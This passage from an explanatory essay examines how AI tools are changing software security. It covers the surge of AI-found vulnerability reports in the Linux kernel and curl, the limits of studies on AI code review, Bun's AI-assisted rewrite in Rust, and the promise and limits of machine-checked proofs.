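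Willy Tarreau, a long-time maintainer of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), wrote that reports to the kernel's private security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most were correct, but the list now received duplicates every day, which had never happened before. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list almost entirely unmanageable, and Tom's Hardware describes maintainers pointing people to fixes made weeks earlier. Kroah-Hartman, in *LLMs and the kernel security process*, estimates that even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time. His slides also mention funding for a full-time developer to help the security team. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, reports that under new rules, bugs found with AI go through the public process, because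 so many people find the same ones that keeping them secret only delays the fix.

Overloaded maintainers have less time to check new code, so the flood of patches could also let more bugs in. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes the kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes, who stopped reviewing code outside the areas he maintains because of the volume of AI-generated changes. In the same week, the lead developer of one part of the kernel told Torvalds that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, but Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point.

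### Why more published vulnerabilities may mean better searching

In August, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, published a chart of vulnerabilities per release. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports about 500 for most releases since version 6.9, roughly 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2. A Russian report on the chart, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), gives over 1,500 for 7.2.

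These are vulnerabilities that developers fixed during each release, not ones they introduced. The count was flat for years and then more than doubled in one release, which matches the pattern for better searching in the table above. Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, joked that some random tools seemed to have got a bit better at finding bugs. He also noted that version 5.15 introduced more of the known vulnerabilities than any other release. It came out in 2021, when few people had a code-generation model. But newer releases have had less time for their bugs to surface, so their totals will grow.

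The best way to tell old bugs from new ones is to find the change that introduced each bug, which Linux kernel developers normally tag in the fix, according to LWN, a news site about Linux. If most of the bugs found in 2026 date from before 2021, AI can't have written them. Examples from other projects also suggest that the bugs are old. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes a June release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of which had been there since 2001. But these examples are hand-picked, and Mozilla published only a small sample of its reports, so the typical bug could be much newer.

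Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in June, 622 in July and 974 in September, according to Slashdot, and Oracle fixed 1,449 in a single month. The Register, which Slashdot quotes, attributes the rise to AI tools that find more flaws. These tools probably explain most of the rise, but without knowing when the flaws were introduced, nobody outside these companies can rule out a contribution from new AI-written code.

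Projects also differ in how they count bugs. In the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, Mozilla put 316 bugs from Firefox 150 under three entries, one of which covers 154 bugs. The Linux kernel's developers published 432 entries in less than two days in July. They treat a bug as a vulnerability whenever they can't be sure it isn't one, according to Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but takes no part in the process. Comparing Firefox and Linux by number of entries would therefore be meaningless.

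Duplicate reports give some indication of how many bugs remain. Suppose one team finds 50 bugs in a program, another finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's bugs, so if the teams searched independently, it probably found about 40% of all the bugs, which makes roughly 100 in total. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. Tarreau's daily duplicates suggest that searchers are covering a good part of what current tools can find. But people using similar models will tend to find the same bugs, which makes the total look smaller than it is, and a better model may find bugs that none of today's tools can. Stenberg wrote in May that new bugs in curl were slowly becoming harder to find, but the November scan still produced 41.

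### AI review of new code

Besides finding bugs in old code, AI can review new code so that fewer bugs are added. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* examined 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code that ChatGPT had written for developers. The researchers used scanners and their own inspection to confirm 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files, then gave those files to three models from 2025. The models detected between 44 and 46 of the vulnerabilities, about 80%, and repaired between 42 and 44. In a similar test in October 2024, detection and repair rates were about 50%.

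These rates may overstate how well the models do, because the test left out any vulnerability that the scanners missed. The study also gives no overall rate of false alarms, only an example in which the models reported several weaknesses in a harmless line that wrote to an error log. Even a low rate would matter, because only about 2% of the pieces of code had a confirmed vulnerability. In 1,000 such pieces, a reviewer that catches 80% would find about 17 of the 21 vulnerable ones. If it also flagged 5% of the clean ones, it would raise about 49 false alarms, and about three out of four warnings would be wrong. False alarms help explain why running a test made such a difference at Mozilla, and why developers rejected more than half of the CodeRabbit comments they answered.

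Evidence that AI review reduces bugs in practice is limited. Jellyfish gave an AI reviewer called Bugbot to 18 of its own engineers and compared the 43 working days before with the 43 after.

| Per developer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 11.4 | 23.9 |
| Pull requests sent back for changes | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Bugs filed | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The 20% fall in bugs was from about 49 to about 40 across the whole group, which could easily be chance. Jellyfish had no comparison group, and the second period ran from June to August, when people take holidays. It also says the average pull request shrank from 1,481 lines to 268. If so, each developer submitted about 17,000 lines before and 6,400 after, and bugs per 1,000 lines doubled from 0.16 to 0.34. But Jellyfish gives the same two sizes for a different comparison, between users and non-users nine months later, so it may have mixed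 up the two comparisons. The trial shows little more than that these engineers sent smaller changes more often.

Curl also has AI tools check pull requests, in addition to its human reviewers. Stenberg writes that the tools' comments regularly lead to fixes and that curl's code would be worse without them, but he gives no numbers.

### Rewriting programs in safer languages

Another way to remove bugs is to rewrite a program in a language that rules out some kinds of error. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects code that uses memory after freeing it, a common cause of crashes and vulnerabilities. Programmers can turn this protection off in sections they mark "unsafe". Rewriting a large program used to take years, so few teams did it.

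Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that he rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days. The original was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. One copy translated each piece of code, and two others checked it for mistakes. Bun already had a very large set of tests written in a third language, so the team could run the same tests on the old and new versions. Sumner merged the Rust version only when it passed them all. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

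By July the new version had fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the old one. In one case, the old version kept using more memory each time it built a project, reaching 6.7 gigabytes after 2,000 builds, while the new one levelled off at about 0.6. The rewrite also introduced 19 known bugs, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but work differently. For example, one line added a file to a list as part of checking a result. Zig runs such lines in every version of a program, but Rust leaves them out of the version that users get, so the feature broke only for users.

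Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he had reason to present the result favorably, though he describes the new bugs in unusual detail. The 19 are only the ones people had noticed by July, when the new version was still a preview. The 128 include leaks the team went looking for after the switch, so Rust doesn't account for the whole improvement. About 4% of the new code is in unsafe sections. But one outside company, Prisma, tested the Rust version against problems it had met in the old one and chose it for a new service.

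The benefit of a rewrite depends on how many of a program's bugs are memory errors, and Bun had many. Stenberg counts 81 vulnerabilities in curl in 2026 up to November, of which a language like Rust would probably have prevented 14, or 17%. Other people used AI to rewrite curl in Rust in about three weeks, during which the original project made more than 200 bug fixes that the copy still lacked. A rewrite therefore helps most when the program's own team adopts it. It would do little for newcomers' web applications, because languages such as JavaScript and Python already prevent most memory errors. In the audit of 200 live applications, the most common fault was showing people data they should not see, which no mainstream language prevents.

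### Programs with proofs

Unlike a test, which checks a program on particular inputs, a proof covers every possible input. The developer writes a specification, which states mathematically what the program must do. A program called a proof checker then verifies every step of an argument that the code always meets the specification. For the online shop, the specification might be that delivery is free for every total of 50 euros or more and costs 5 euros for every smaller one. If a programmer typed "greater than 50" instead of "50 or more", the code would charge for delivery at exactly 50 euros. No valid proof could then exist, so nobody would have to think of testing that value to find the mistake.

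Proving software correct used to take too much work for almost all projects. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, needed about 20 person-years to prove fewer than 10,000 lines of C correct. AI could greatly reduce this work. A model can write the proof, and because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, no person has to read the proof or the code.

Somebody has to read the specification. If the shop owner asks for free delivery "over 50 euros" and the model writes that into the specification, the checker will approve a program that charges for delivery at exactly 50, even if she meant delivery to be free at that price. A specification can also leave things out. If it requires only that a list of orders come out sorted by date, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A proof that the shop's page shows a customer her own orders doesn't cover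 what the database reveals to somebody who bypasses the page.

Proofs also rest on assumptions about everything around the program. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that came with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, caused by wrong assumptions about the surrounding software and by mistakes in specifications and proof tools. They found none in the parts the proofs covered, which is strong evidence for proofs and also shows where the remaining bugs will be. The hard part for newcomers would be saying exactly what they want and noticing what is missing, which they already have trouble with.

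### Who benefits

Firefox, Linux and curl have experienced maintainers, large test suites and many outsiders with a reason to look for bugs. Anthropic's scanning service is for critical open-source projects, and a curl maintainer had to apply to join. A hairdresser's booking app would not qualify, and probably only an attacker would search it for bugs without being asked. TechSpot (2026) reports that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects, so searching no longer depends on access to one company's model.

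The tools work on newcomers' applications too. Deng and colleagues used ordinary coding agents to find the flaws in their audit. Another agent then tested the reported flaws on the live sites, and people confirmed 92% of those that remained. Few newcomers could sort through the thousands of reports that come before that test, but a hosting service could run the whole procedure automatically and show the owner only the flaws that remain.

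The benefit of automatic scans like Lovable's would depend on what owners do with the results. The scans' catch rate is unknown, but if a scan caught 80% of the 5.9 vulnerabilities in the audit's average application, 1.2 would remain if the owner accepted every fix and 3.5 if she accepted half. Lovable could measure the effect by turning on the scans for a random half of new projects and auditing both halves the same way.

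Vulnerability scans also don't address most of the owner's ordinary bugs. An AI reviewer can detect when code contradicts a comment beside it, which Stenberg lists as one advantage over older analysers. But it can't identify as a bug that a school's list of unpaid pupils includes those who paid in cash, unless somebody has written down that they should be left out.

Newcomers benefit indirectly when experts fix the shared components their applications use, provided the fix reaches them. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power company whose scanner had found an old copy of curl's library, with several known vulnerabilities, on a Windows computer. Curl's developers had already fixed the flaws, but another program had installed the copy, and only that program's maker could safely replace it. A service that hosts its customers' applications can update such components for all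 of them, but an application that runs elsewhere keeps the old copy if its maker no longer maintains it.

Bugs also last longer when the person who wrote the code is gone. Qu (2026) analyzed the Linux kernel's history and found that, on average, developers fixed their own bugs after 0.88 years, while bugs fixed by someone else lasted 2.59 years. Part of the gap probably exists because people catch their own mistakes while they are still working on the code. In a vibe-coded application, though, nobody ever knew the code well, and the agent that wrote it may keep no record of its reasons.
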